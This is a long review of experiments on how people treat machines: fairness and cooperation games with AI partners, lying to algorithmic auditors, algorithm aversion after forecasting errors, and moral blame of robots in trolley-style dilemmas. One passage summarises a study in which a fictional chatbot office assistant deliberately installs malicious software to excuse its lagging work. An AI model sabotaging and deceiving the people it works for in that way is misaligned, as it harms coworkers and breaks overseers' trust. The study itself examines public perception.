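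In April 2024, 72 students played against two other students and then against ChatGPT and Claude. Their average choice was 29 against students and 23 against the models. The number who chose zero rose from 3 against students to 11 against the models. When asked why, six of those 11 mentioned the models' ability to reason, and four expected the models to cooperate by choosing zero so that everyone could share the prize. The evidence for the "cooperation" in the paper's title is therefore mostly the comments of a few students.

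Every student faced the models after playing the human games, so some of the drop may reflect practice. In one of the four sessions, the three-player game against humans was the first task. Without that session, the average gap shrinks to about 4 points and is no longer significant, though zero is still more common against the models.

The students who chose zero were wrong about these models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, which both picked 50. With two players on 50 and one on zero, the target is

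2/3 × (50 + 50 + 0) / 3 ≈ 22.2

Zero is 22.2 away from this and 50 is 27.8 away, so the students who overestimated the models still won. Any number below 50 would have won. Both models are now long out of date, and the students' expectations may be too.

*LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (2026) offers some evidence that people can cooperate with language-model agents, openly declared to be machines, as much as they do with each other. They did so when the agents were imperfectly fair, but not when the agents were selfish or altruistic. The result for altruistic agents fits the exploitation results, because people can take advantage of an agent that is generous no matter how they treat it.

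This is harder to reconcile with the 2019 experiment, where S++ also rewarded cooperation and punished defection but still did worse once people knew it was a machine. One difference is that language models can talk to their partners and make commitments before a game. That may not be enough by itself, since Karpus and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which people cooperated less with a talking robot than with other people. *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* (Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025) points to another possible remedy, which is to make rewards and punishments depend on how players behave.

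### Who gets the machine's money

Unlike defecting against another person, defecting against a program may take money from nobody, in which case keeping the money is hardly selfish. Participants seem well aware of this. In a survey reported in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023), 299 people rated how much machines need or desire money. The average was 26 out of 100, compared with 83 for humans.

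Experimenters have rarely told participants where a machine's winnings go. Von Schenk and colleagues read the instructions of 160 experiments and found no information about this in 132 of them. In two experiments the programmer received the machine's earnings, and in seven an uninvolved person did. In another fourteen, experimenters told participants that the machine earned the money, and in five that nobody did.

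The researchers, who worked with the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, then compared all these arrangements in one online experiment with 1,198 people in the US. Some played a dictator game, in which one player simply decides how to divide money and the other has no say. Others played a version in which the partner first made a kind or an unkind move. Everyone made 30 choices between a more selfish and a more generous split, and one of the choices counted for real money. Across both games, this is how often they chose the generous split:

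| Who receives the partner's money | Generous choices |
|---|---|
| A human partner | 30% |
| An uninvolved person behind the machine | 24% |
| The programmer behind the machine | 24% |
| No information | 14% |
| The machine itself | 13% |
| Nobody | 9% |

When a machine played on behalf of a person, the gap between how people treated it and how they treated a human partner was roughly two thirds smaller than when it played for no one. *Social Preferences Towards Machines and Humans*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that in the dictator game alone, having the machine play for a person almost doubled sharing compared with giving no information. Perceived stakes therefore seem to explain much of the reluctance to be fair to machines that earlier studies reported.

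The researchers also estimated how much weight people put on their partner's money. For someone who is already ahead, the model is

satisfaction = (1 − β) × own money + β × partner's money

An extra £1 for the partner adds β to the person's utility, and giving up £x subtracts (1 − β)x, so the person would pay at most £β / (1 − β). With a human partner, β was 0.35, so people would give up about 54p to provide £1. With a person behind the machine, β was about 0.25, so they would give up about 33p. β was close to zero when no human benefited or when participants had no information.

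When people were behind, the weight they put on their partner's money was near zero with every kind of partner. Von Schenk and colleagues interpret this as equal envy towards humans and machines. A better reading might be that people who were behind hardly cared whether their partner gained or lost money, which makes the result weak support for the idea that people envy machines.

A kind first move by the machine also made people more generous only when a human would benefit. This seems to conflict with Nass's finding that people return a computer's favours. The difference may be that Nass's participants repaid help with help, whereas here they would have had to give a machine money it could not use.

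After playing, 42% of participants who had not been told where the money went said that nobody received it, and 4% said that the experimenter kept it. Among 150 people who only read the instructions and had no money at stake, the figures were 18% and 21%. Some players seem to have persuaded themselves that their selfishness was harmless. If so, the 132 experiments that did not tell participants where the money went measured a mixture of how people feel about machines and what they chose to believe about the money.

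The stakes explanation has limits, however. People were still less generous to a person behind a machine than to a person they faced directly, although the money reached a human in both cases. The kind of beneficiary also matters. In one of their replications, Karpus and colleagues described the AI as earning money for the institution it represented, and second players in the trust game still exploited it. An institution may be too abstract for people to care much about.

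The same problem arises when a language model acts for someone. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, ran an online experiment with 3,552 people in which ChatGPT could decide for a participant's partner. When it did, participants became less fair, less trusting, less trustworthy and less cooperative, and they coordinated less well. If people cared only about who gains and loses, handing the partner's decisions to a machine should have mattered much less.

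Some of the hostility may be aimed at the people who use the machines. In Niszczota and Gruetzner's *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), participants could pay to destroy the earnings of others who had used a language model for a task. The more someone had relied on the model, the more participants destroyed. Participants were also suspicious of denials, and imposed harsher punishment on people who said they had not used a model than on people who actually had not.

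### Lying to a machine

Experiments on honesty can also separate the effect of stakes from that of social pressure. In a typical experiment, someone privately observes a random event, such as a die roll, and is paid more for reporting a better result. Any money gained by lying comes from the researchers, whether the report goes to a person or a machine.

*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* summarises a 2022 study by Alain Cohn, Tobias Gesche and Michel Maréchal, which found that people cheated significantly more when they dealt with a machine than with a person. It made no difference whether they communicated by voice or text, or whether the machine had human-like features. Dishonest people preferred to deal with a machine when given the choice. Biener and Waeber reported in 2024 that people were also more honest with a human than with a chatbot. Both teams attributed the difference mainly to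 people's concern about how they look to others and to the belief that machines have less agency.

If people mind being seen as liars, a machine that seems to notice them might also restrain them. Some experiments have found this. People cheated less in the presence of a robot or digital avatar that signalled awareness of the situation than they did alone, even when it had no power to intervene. So a machine can create some social pressure, though apparently less than a person. (People can also leave the lying to an AI, which lets them share the moral burden, but in these experiments they had to do it themselves.)

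No one in the experiments by Cohn's and Biener's teams risked being caught. In *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, Protte and Mir Djawadi added that risk in a laboratory experiment with 170 students in Germany. Each student privately drew a card numbered from 1 to 6 and reported the number on a computer. One student per session won €15 times the reported number, subject to an audit. Unknown to the students, 95 of the 100 cards were twos, so almost any higher report was a lie.

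Higher reports were more likely to trigger a check, and larger lies were more likely to bring a penalty. A student who drew a 2 and reported a 6 faced a 60% chance of a check, followed by a two-thirds chance of a penalty that cut the prize to €15. The average prize was therefore

0.6 × €90 + 0.4 × €15 = €60

compared with €30 for telling the truth. Smaller lies paid less on average, so a student who cared only about the average prize would have reported a 6.

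The auditor was either the experimenter, who drew numbered balls from urns, or a computer program that followed the same rules. When students knew those rules, the type of auditor made almost no difference. About 48% lied to the human and 49% to the machine, by an average of 2.3 and 2.4 numbers respectively. Two other groups knew only that a human or a machine would decide whether to check and penalise them. In these groups, 40% lied to the human and 58% to the machine. That difference was not significant, but the lies to the machine were bigger. Of the 38 students who faced a machine with hidden rules, 18 reported a 6, compared with only 9 of the 43 who faced a human with hidden rules.

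The result under open rules seems to contradict Cohn, Gesche and Maréchal. Detection may be the reason, because students who can calculate the risk of a penalty may focus on that and forget who is checking. But the design also removed much of the social pressure, since every student typed the report into a computer in a private cubicle and only the winner, about one in 17, would be audited. Lying is probably harder when someone is waiting for the answer.

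It is less clear why hiding the rules made lies to a machine so much larger. Students in all four groups thought humans more prone to error and more likely to use discretion. Someone facing a human with unknown rules might therefore hope that a small lie would get by. A machine might seem likely to treat all lies alike, which would make it sensible to tell either the truth or the biggest lie available. Hiding the rules also made lies to a human auditor larger, but by less. Tax offices often keep their selection rules secret to deter fraud, and the experiment suggests that with an automated auditor this secrecy could make the remaining fraud more extreme. Each group had about 40 students, so this needs a larger test before anyone changes an audit policy.

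## How people react when an algorithm makes a mistake, from 2015

While games of fairness and honesty test how people treat a machine, forecasting experiments test whether people rely on one when their earnings depend on its accuracy. Much of the research on reactions to machine error grew out of one set of forecasting experiments that Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey ran at the University of Pennsylvania and online.

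### Betting on a model or a person

In their first experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues asked 361 people to act as university admissions officers. Participants read facts about real MBA students, such as test scores, essay quality and work experience, and predicted each student's success as a percentile among classmates. A statistical model also predicted these percentiles from the same facts.

One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the right answer after each. Another watched the model make 15 forecasts and also saw the answers. A third group did both, and a fourth had no practice. Everyone then made a single choice to have their pay depend on either their own next ten forecasts or the model's. The pay was $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

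The model was more accurate than the participants, with an average error of 22 percentiles compared with 27. The financial advantage was small, since the model's forecasts would have earned $1.78 on average and the participants' own forecasts $1.38.

Three more experiments varied this design. Two used an easier task, ranking US states by their number of airline passengers, in which people made almost twice as much error as the model. The third used the MBA students again, but people chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's. Across the experiments, most people who knew nothing about the model's performance bet on it. The table shows how much less likely people were to bet on the model if they had watched both it and the human make forecasts, compared with people who had not watched the model. The drops are estimates based on the published significance tests.

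| Task | Alternative to the model | Extra error in the human forecasts | Drop in share choosing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBA students (361 people) | Own forecasts | 21% | 40 points |
| Airline passengers (410 people) | Own forecasts | 96% | 13 points |
| Airline passengers (1,036 people) | Own forecasts | 93% | 15 points |
| MBA students (354 people) | A stranger's forecasts | 21% | 24 points |

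Most people who watched both forecasters saw the model do better. If we leave out those who saw the human do better, the drop is still significant in three of the four experiments, but not in the smaller airline experiment. Dietvorst and colleagues ran the larger airline experiment as a check because some similar earlier studies had given weaker results.

These participants had watched 10 or 15 forecasts in a row, most of them wrong to some degree. The experiments therefore don't show how people react to a single mistake, like the GPS device's one bad detour.

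### Whether people forgive humans more

The table shows that people use a model less after watching it perform, but not whether they judge humans as harshly.

Watching the human make forecasts did not significantly reduce the share of people who bet on the human. It significantly lowered confidence in the human's forecasts in only one of the four experiments, whereas watching the model lowered confidence in the model in all four. The claim that people forgive humans more is based on these results, but in three of the experiments participants were judging their own forecasts. People who stay confident after making bad forecasts may be overconfident rather than lenient towards humans in general.

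Only the last experiment used another person, and the contrast there is much weaker. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model was 3.30 among people who had seen nothing and 2.86 among those who had watched only the model, a drop of 0.44. Average confidence in the stranger was 3.11 among people who had seen nothing and 2.79 among those who had watched only the stranger, a drop of 0.32. With fewer than 100 people in each group, the difference between those drops could easily be chance. The stranger's errors were about 15% larger, so even equal drops would suggest some leniency toward the stranger. Still, this is weak support for the paper's statement that people lose confidence faster in algorithms than in humans who make "the same mistake", since nobody in these experiments saw a human and a model make the same mistakes.

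Some of the lost confidence was justified. In the first experiment, people without practice guessed that the model would be within 5 percentiles of the truth 47% of the time, but the real figure was about 18%. People who had watched only the model guessed 28%, which was still too high. However, they wrongly concluded that they would do better themselves.

In 2017, Andrew Prahl and Lyn Van Swol more directly compared how people respond to advice from a person and from an automated system. They did not replicate the general preference for human advice that earlier studies had reported. But after bad advice, people reduced their use of automated advice significantly more than their use of human advice.

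In 2021 Laetitia Renier and colleagues published a study of forgiveness in which participants read stories about a person or an algorithm making an error in recruitment or finance. Participants found the algorithm's error less acceptable, felt worse about it and were less forgiving, whether the error was serious or minor. But they also blamed the algorithm less. Perhaps they were less forgiving because they didn't see the algorithm as something that could be at fault, and so saw little to forgive.

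Together, these studies give good evidence that people rely on an algorithm less after seeing it make a mistake, and moderate evidence that they react less strongly to another person's mistakes.

### Why trust falls

Many people tolerate some errors from machines. In the large airline experiment, among participants who thought the model more likely than themselves to be exactly right, 55% of those who had seen it perform bet on it, compared with 63% of those who had not. The idea that people expect machines to be perfect, which dates from 2002, is still popular, however. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* (2025) describes users as treating any error as evidence that a system is fundamentally inadequate.

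The same experiment shows that people do expect too much of machines. Participants without practice thought the model would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got about 6. They thought they would get 17 right themselves, but they got about 2. Proportionally, they overrated themselves more than the model, so high expectations alone can't explain why it was mostly the model that lost out.

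Many people still reject an algorithm's forecasts when they are warned in advance that it makes errors. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) told all participants beforehand that a model for predicting school test scores was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to accept its forecasts unchanged or do without them, only 32% chose the model in a laboratory experiment and 47% did online. Since everyone received the warning, these figures can't show whether it made people more or less likely to choose the model.

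Another explanation is that people think machines can't learn. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues' participants rated the human forecaster better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, but rated the model better at weighing information consistently and avoiding obvious mistakes. In seven preregistered studies published in 2022, Taly Reich, Alex Kaju and Sam Maglio found that people avoid algorithms partly because they assume that algorithms, unlike humans, can't learn from mistakes. Drawing attention to an algorithm's ability to learn made people more willing to use it. Benedikt Berger and colleagues had reported a similar result in 2021. People in their experiment relied equally on human and algorithmic advisers they didn't know. A difference appeared once they had seen the advisers err, and showing that an adviser could learn offset the effect of seeing those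 errors.

People barely improved with practice in the MBA task, despite the belief that humans would learn. In the one 2015 experiment where all 206 participants practised alongside the model, their average error was 29.1 percentiles over 15 practice forecasts with feedback and 28.6 over the next ten. The model's error was 22.6.

Overconfidence also plays a part. In that experiment, some participants earned money for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, which is much easier than getting within 5. They became more confident in their own forecasts but no more confident in the model's, and were less likely to choose the model. People also seemed more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves. But overconfidence can't fully explain the drop in choosing the model, because it also appeared when the alternative was a stranger.

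### The appeal of a perfect answer

*People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, a 2020 paper by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti, explains this rejection mainly by how people judge errors, whether a human or a machine makes them. In nine studies with 4,820 participants, each extra unit of error bothered people less than the one before. An error of 2 seems much worse than no error, while an error of 12 seems hardly worse than an error of 10. This makes people willing to gamble on a method that is sometimes exactly right, even if it is sometimes far off.

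For illustration, suppose someone's dissatisfaction is the square root of the error. A model that is always off by 9 causes a dissatisfaction of √9 = 3. A person who is exactly right half the time and off by 25 the other half causes an average dissatisfaction of

0.5 × √0 + 0.5 × √25 = 2.5

The person's average error is 12.5, well above the model's 9, but the person still seems the more attractive choice.

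*What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, an article from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, describes experiments in which people would pay more to upgrade to a model with a better chance of a perfect forecast than to other models with the same average performance and expected earnings. In other experiments, the researchers made the outcome harder to predict, and more people chose their own forecasts even though the algorithm still used the best possible strategy.

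Diminishing sensitivity alone doesn't seem to explain that last result. Suppose bad luck adds 11 to every error in the example. The model is now always off by 20, and the person is off by 11 or 36. Dissatisfaction is √20 ≈ 4.5 with the model and (√11 + √36) / 2 ≈ 4.7 with the person, so the model becomes the better choice. People who prefer their own judgment in an unpredictable situation must also believe that they can still be exactly right when the algorithm can't. Chicago Booth's article reports that participants believed this, even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average.

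The 2015 airline experiments don't fit this account well, because every group in them thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right. But ranking states is fairly predictable, and the model's forecasts correlated 0.92 with the real ranks, compared with 0.53 in the MBA task. The share of people choosing the model fell more among the MBA students, as one would expect if unpredictability matters. However, the experiments also differed in other ways. The MBA participants bet on ten forecasts in a laboratory, while the airline participants bet on one online.

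Dietvorst has also suggested that people treat human judgement as the default and ask only whether the algorithm is good enough to replace it. In a study Chicago Booth describes, participants who had read that an algorithm usually missed their performance goal stuck with human forecasts even when they thought the algorithm would do better. This would explain why publishing an algorithm's error rate by itself can be harmful. An error of 17.5 percentiles sounds bad to someone who doesn't know that people are typically wrong by about 25.

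These explanations are compatible, and I would not expect one experiment to settle which matters most.

### Distrust of other machines

A mistake by one machine can also reduce trust in others. Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung studied this with stories about government welfare programmes. According to *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025), their 13 experiments with more than 3,000 people showed that an algorithm's failure affected opinions of other algorithms more than a person's failure affected opinions of other people. Participants saw algorithms as more similar to one another than people are.

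Some of this is reasonable. If two offices use the same software, a fault in one is probably a fault in the other, whereas two officials are never copies of each other. But separately built algorithms can differ a great deal, so a failure of one is much weaker evidence about another.

Manoli and colleagues tested whether one assistant's bad behaviour similarly affects how people judge others of its kind. In their first experiment, 720 people read about an office assistant, either a human or a chatbot. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, which disrupted everyone's work. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software and nothing went wrong. Participants then rated how likely assistants of that kind were to act immorally, on a scale from 1 to 7. The bad behaviour raised the average rating from 2.7 to 3.9 for chatbots and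 from 2.7 to 3.5 for humans. The two increases did not differ significantly.

In the second experiment, the assistant had a name, Ezal, and 684 participants rated "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general". An AI's bad behaviour raised the rating of AIs from 2.5 to 3.6, while a human's left the rating of humans almost unchanged, at 4.1 and 4.2.

The paper calls this a double standard, but a simpler explanation is that most people know far less about AI systems than about humans. Everyone has met thousands of humans, so a story about one more should hardly change their opinion of humanity. A new example of an AI can reasonably count for more. Participants' opinion of AIs was easier to change, but even after reading about the malicious AI, they thought AIs in general were less likely than humans to act immorally.

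Deliberate sabotage is also different from a bad forecast. These experiments support the idea that distrust spreads between machines, but because they concern moral character, they don't show how far distrust would spread after an unintentional error.

### Letting people adjust the forecast

The best-known remedy is to give people some control. In the 2016 laboratory experiment, only 32% of participants chose a model they couldn't change, but 76% chose it when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. In another group, which could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts completely, 73% chose the model.

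A second experiment, with 816 people online, tested how much control people need:

| Largest adjustment allowed | Chose the model | Average adjustment made |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |

People found the option to adjust the model's forecasts by 2 percentiles almost as attractive as the option to adjust them by 10, even though 2 percentiles is trivial for a model that is typically wrong by 17.5. People who could adjust the forecasts also performed better than those who couldn't, because more of them used the model.

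In a supplementary study, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were also more willing to use another participant's forecasts if they could modify them. Adjustment may work because people like to have a say in the result, whether the forecast comes from a person or an algorithm. So even though it increases reliance on algorithms, it doesn't show that the original reluctance was specific to them.

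The remedy also seems to keep working after people learn how well they did. An earlier draft of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* describes an experiment in which 818 people first made ten forecasts using the model, with or without being able to adjust it, and then learned how well they had done. Only those who had to use the model unchanged became significantly less satisfied after the feedback. When everyone chose a method for ten more forecasts, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the model chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who hadn't. Most people in every group preferred to be able to adjust it. Those who could adjust the model may have been more tolerant because the errors of an adjusted forecast were partly their own, and people in the 2015 experiments took their own errors lightly.

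Limiting the size of adjustments protects accuracy. In the second round, people who could adjust by up to 10 percentiles had an average error of 17.9, about the same as those who used the model alone. People who could adjust freely averaged 20.3, and those who ignored the model averaged 24.5. Participants chose these methods themselves, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

But a limit could do harm when people have information the model lacks. The draft cites a study of supply-chain companies in which experts' large adjustments improved the forecasts while their small ones were unnecessary. A cap of 2 percentiles would allow only the small ones. In Meehl's example of the professor with a broken leg, someone would have to overrule the formula rather than adjust it slightly.

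### Explanations and other remedies

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) compared two ways to win people's trust in a model, showing them how it works and letting them adjust its forecasts. They asked 280 people to predict how many bikes a rental scheme would hire out in a given hour. The model used six facts, such as temperature and time of day, and half the participants saw charts of how each one affected its predictions.

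Letting people adjust the model's predictions worked about as well as before. Of those who could change the predictions by up to 50 bikes, 74% chose the model, compared with 51% of those who couldn't change them. Of the people who saw the charts, 64% chose the model, compared with 60% of those who didn't. That difference was not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit, since the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 18.

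The charts also had limits as explanations. Participants saw them before they knew they would have to choose, and the charts described the model's general logic rather than how it made a particular prediction. Explanations that people can explore, or that cover the specific case, might work better.

People who could freely change the model's bike predictions made them worse on average, with an average error of 100 bikes compared with about 80 for the model alone. But 68 of the 280 participants predicted more accurately than the model, and 67 of those had been able to see its predictions. Some people can evidently improve on a model if they see its answer first.

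*Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) combined 89 effect sizes from 32 experiments on remedies for algorithm aversion. The average effect was small, at 0.23. Changes to the setting in which people meet the algorithm had the largest effect, at 0.55. The most promising ideas included telling people how many others had found the algorithm useful and presenting the task as more objective.

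For comparison, the increases from 47% to about 70% in the 2016 online experiment and from 51% to 74% in the bike experiment both correspond to an effect size of roughly 0.5. Letting people adjust a forecast is therefore about twice as effective as the average remedy. However, these figures don't measure whether people came to rely on algorithms for the right reasons. Telling people that an algorithm is popular would presumably also increase the use of a bad one.

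### Language models

In the forecasting experiments, people had to commit to a model for a whole series of forecasts or reject it. Users of a language model rarely face that choice, because they can ignore one answer, ask again, check a fact elsewhere or edit the text. *The guarded engagement loop* (2026) argues that people who see a language model make mistakes may therefore keep using it but change how they use it. It also notes that reactions to algorithmic error vary more than early findings suggested, depending on the task, the user's expertise and how easily the user can check the output.

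This would make lost trust harder to detect. Someone who stops giving a language model difficult work, or gives it less information, still counts as a user. The paper suggests that such caution could lead to poor answers, which then seem to confirm that the system is unreliable. The proposed mechanism is plausible, but establishing it would require an experiment that varies how people use the model.

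People don't necessarily start out distrusting language models either, even on moral questions. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment in which 658 people considered ethical dilemmas. In the pilot study, about 60% preferred the AI's advice to a human expert's. The main experiment was designed to test whether people discount good advice because it comes from an algorithm, which is a separate question from how they react to bad advice.

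In the 2016 experiments, most people were satisfied when they could adjust an algorithm's output by 2 percentiles. A person who edits a language model's draft has far more control than that, while someone who receives an automated decision on a loan or a benefit claim usually has none. If control matters as much as those experiments suggest, the same error rate should reduce trust in a system more when it decides alone than when it helps someone write.

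## Moral judgement of a machine that causes harm, from 2015

A forecaster who makes an error loses some trust, but when a decision kills or injures someone, people also ask whether it was wrong and how much blame the decision-maker deserves. In 2015, Bertram Malle and colleagues published the first comparison of people's moral judgements of humans and robots. Later researchers have run similar comparisons with many thousands of people, nearly always using short written stories in which either a machine or a person acts alone.

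### The robot at the railway switch

Malle and colleagues adapted the trolley problem, a puzzle about whether to kill one person to save several. Their story takes place in a coal mine, where a train carrying four miners has lost its brakes and is heading for a wall. Either a repairman or an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" can divert it onto a side rail. That would save the four but kill another miner, who is working there in a headset. Participants learned what the repairman or robot decided and then judged the decision. Scheutz and Malle, in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, summarise the results:

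| Decision | Thought it morally wrong | Average blame (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman diverts the train | 49% | 60 |
| Robot diverts the train | 13% | 40 |
| Repairman does nothing | 15% | 12 |
| Robot does nothing | 30% | 29 |

Both the robot and the repairman got more blame for diverting the train than for doing nothing, but the difference was much smaller for the robot. *How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues, 2021) simplifies this a little too much when it says that people blame humans for pulling the lever and robots for not pulling it. People seem to excuse a person who can't bring himself to kill someone, and they are less ready to excuse a robot.

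Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, suggest that people can easily imagine why a person would hold back, but find this harder with a robot. They compared blame for a human and a robot in Japan and the US, using a variant in which opening a chute saves the four miners but drops another to his death. When the agent opened the chute, average blame was about the same for the human (41) and the robot (42). When the agent did nothing, average blame was 14 for the human and 24 for the robot. The pattern was similar in both countries, although the difference for doing nothing was not significant among the Americans alone.

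These averages, and the finding based on them, apply only to people who accept that a robot can be blamed. Among participants who read about a robot, 19% of the Japanese and 25% of the Americans rejected that idea, for example because a robot only follows its program, and were left out. If all of them had given the robot no blame, including them would cut its average to about 33 for opening the chute and 19 for leaving it shut. The robot would then get less blame than a human for opening the chute, and only slightly more for leaving it shut.

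The difference also depends on details of the story. Scheutz and Malle wrote a version in which the train slows because it hits the lone miner, so his death is the means of saving the others rather than a side effect. Among 199 people, 36% thought it wrong to divert the train and 16% thought it wrong not to, whether a repairman or a robot made the decision. The new text also put more stress on saving lives, which may have contributed to this result. Malle and Scheutz write in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* that the difference can disappear if the agent decides to "direct the train toward the single miner" instead of switching it "onto the side rail". When Hidalgo and colleagues repeated the original experiment with 200 people, they found only a slight, non-significant difference in the same direction.

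### Whether a machine should decide at all

In the mine stories, the robot already controls the switch. In 2018, Bigman and Gray's *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* examined whether people would want a machine to have that control. Participants in the US and Canada read about either a person or a computer making a life-changing decision. They then rated how appropriate it was for that decision-maker to decide, and whether it should be forbidden. The table shows some of the average ratings, where 5 is the most acceptable. Each comparison involved about 220 to 240 people.

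| Decision | Outcome in the story | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | Not stated | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Granting parole | Not stated | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Drone strike on a terrorist | Misses him and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| Risky surgery on a paralysed child | The child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Risky surgery on a paralysed child | The child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |

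These differences are large, with effect sizes from 0.6 to 1.6. They can't be due only to a fear that machines will decide badly, because in the surgery stories the doctor and the computer made the same choice with the same result. People found a computer that had saved the child no more acceptable than a doctor whose patient had died, though the two ratings come from separate experiments.

Bigman and Gray attribute the aversion to how little mind people perceive in machines. Participants rated the computers as less able than people to think and plan, and almost completely unable to feel. In the experiment where the child died, controlling for these ratings removed the difference in acceptability between the doctor and the computer. This is limited evidence for their explanation, because the ratings mostly reflect whether a participant had read about the doctor or the computer. On a five-point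 scale for the ability to feel, the doctor averaged 4.0 and the computer 1.1. Any other difference between doctors and computers, such as the fact that a doctor can lose a licence, could produce the same result.

A better test is to vary how much mind a machine seems to have. In another of the experiments, 240 people heard the medical computer speak, either in a flat voice that said it had no emotions or in an expressive voice that claimed to have them. The expressive voice raised the computer's rating for the ability to feel from 1.1 to 2.0, but acceptability hardly changed, from 2.29 to 2.43. Bigman and Gray suggest that a machine with feelings may also have unnerved people, cancelling out any benefit. That could be so, but the experiment gives the theory little support. It doesn't refute the theory either, since even the expressive computer seemed to have very little feeling.

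When the doctor and the computer both had a 75% success rate, 7% of participants chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%, 72% chose it. But people who rated only one of the two found a computer with a 95% success rate no more acceptable than one with 75%, even though they had read that doctors averaged 75%. Higher accuracy seems to matter mainly when people have to choose between the two. When people could also choose to have a doctor decide with the computer's advice, 64 out of 100 preferred that, 32 wanted the doctor alone and 4 wanted the computer alone.

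Some people also have reason to fear human decision-makers. In *Threat of racial and economic inequality increases preference for algorithm decision-making*, Bigman, Yam and colleagues argue that algorithms could reduce inequalities in medicine because they are less likely than doctors to make biased decisions. As the title states, people prefer algorithms more when racial and economic inequality is a threat.

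Bigman and Gray asked who should have the job, so someone could give a machine a low rating without blaming it for anything. For example, a person who thinks no computer should ever order a drone strike may well blame the officers who let one do so.

### Outcomes and intentions

Hidalgo and colleagues studied blame in a much wider range of cases. They ran dozens of experiments with 5,904 people in the US. Each scenario had a human version and a machine version, and separate groups rated the two versions for harm, intention and moral wrongness. The scenarios included a car crash, a plagiarised song and a cleaner wiping a bathroom floor with an old national flag.

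The ratings didn't show a consistent bias against machines. People were harsher on machines in accidents, especially when someone was physically hurt, and harsher on humans in cases of unfairness. To explain the difference, the researchers fitted a statistical model to the ratings. In outline it is

wrongness = a + b × harm + c × intention + d × (harm × intention)

People judged how wrong a machine's action was almost entirely by how much harm they thought it caused. Their judgments of humans depended mainly on harm multiplied by intention, so great harm counted for little unless the person also seemed to mean it. César Hidalgo reduces this to the rule that "people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes" in his Scientific American article, *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*.

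One of the scenarios shows how the rule works. On a windy day, a supermarket's delivery vehicle swerves to avoid a falling tree, goes out of control and seriously injures a pedestrian. Suppose that people rate harm and intention from 0 to 10, and that wrongness is simply harm × intention / 10 for a human driver and harm / 2 for a driverless car. These formulas and the numbers that follow are invented for illustration. The injury rates 8 for harm, and the driver's intention rates only 1 because of the tree:

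human driver: 8 × 1 / 10 = 0.8

driverless car: 8 / 2 = 4

The car comes out much worse. Now take away the tree, so that the vehicle seems to steer at the pedestrian on purpose. The harm is still 8, but the driver's intention goes up to 9:

human driver: 8 × 9 / 10 = 7.2

driverless car: 8 / 2 = 4

Without the tree, the driver is a would-be murderer, while the car has malfunctioned badly. Hidalgo and colleagues tested only the version with the tree. As the rule predicts, participants in that version liked the human driver more than the car and thought the driver's action more morally correct.

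They also found that people see human actions as either clearly intended or clearly unintended, but give machines a moderate amount of intention in most cases. In the accident scenarios, participants even tended to see the car's action as slightly more intentional than the driver's. This would widen the gap in the same direction, because only a person can be completely excused for not intending the harm.

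The finding that people judge machines by harm may be partly circular, because the same participants supplied all the ratings, and someone who dislikes what a machine did may exaggerate the harm. Participants rated the pedestrian's injury as more harmful when the car was driverless, although it was the same injury.

Another scenario fits the rule badly. A tsunami is approaching a town of 10,000 people, and either a politician or an algorithm must choose between saving half of them for certain and trying to save everyone with a 50% chance of success. When the gamble failed, people judged the algorithm much more harshly, as the rule predicts if they gave the politician credit for trying. But they also rated the politician much higher when the gamble succeeded and everyone lived. If people judged machines only by outcomes, they should have given the algorithm an excellent rating for saving the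 whole town. People seem to deny machines moral credit as well as excuses. When the decision was to save half the town, they rated the two about equally.

Blame also depends on the kind of accident. Hidalgo and colleagues cite other research in which people blamed human drivers more than automated vehicles for crashes. They note that those crashes were due to mistakes, while the crashes in their own study had outside causes, such as a falling tree. A driver who wasn't paying attention has a worse excuse than one who was avoiding a tree, so both results could be right.

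### Discrimination by an algorithm

Discrimination is the clearest case in which people judge a machine less harshly than a person. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues compared reactions to the same discrimination by a person and by an algorithm, and found that the algorithm caused less outrage. They had predicted this because people see machines as lacking the motivation to be prejudiced. A manager who keeps rejecting women appears to be prejudiced against them, whereas an algorithm that does so appears to have produced a bad result.

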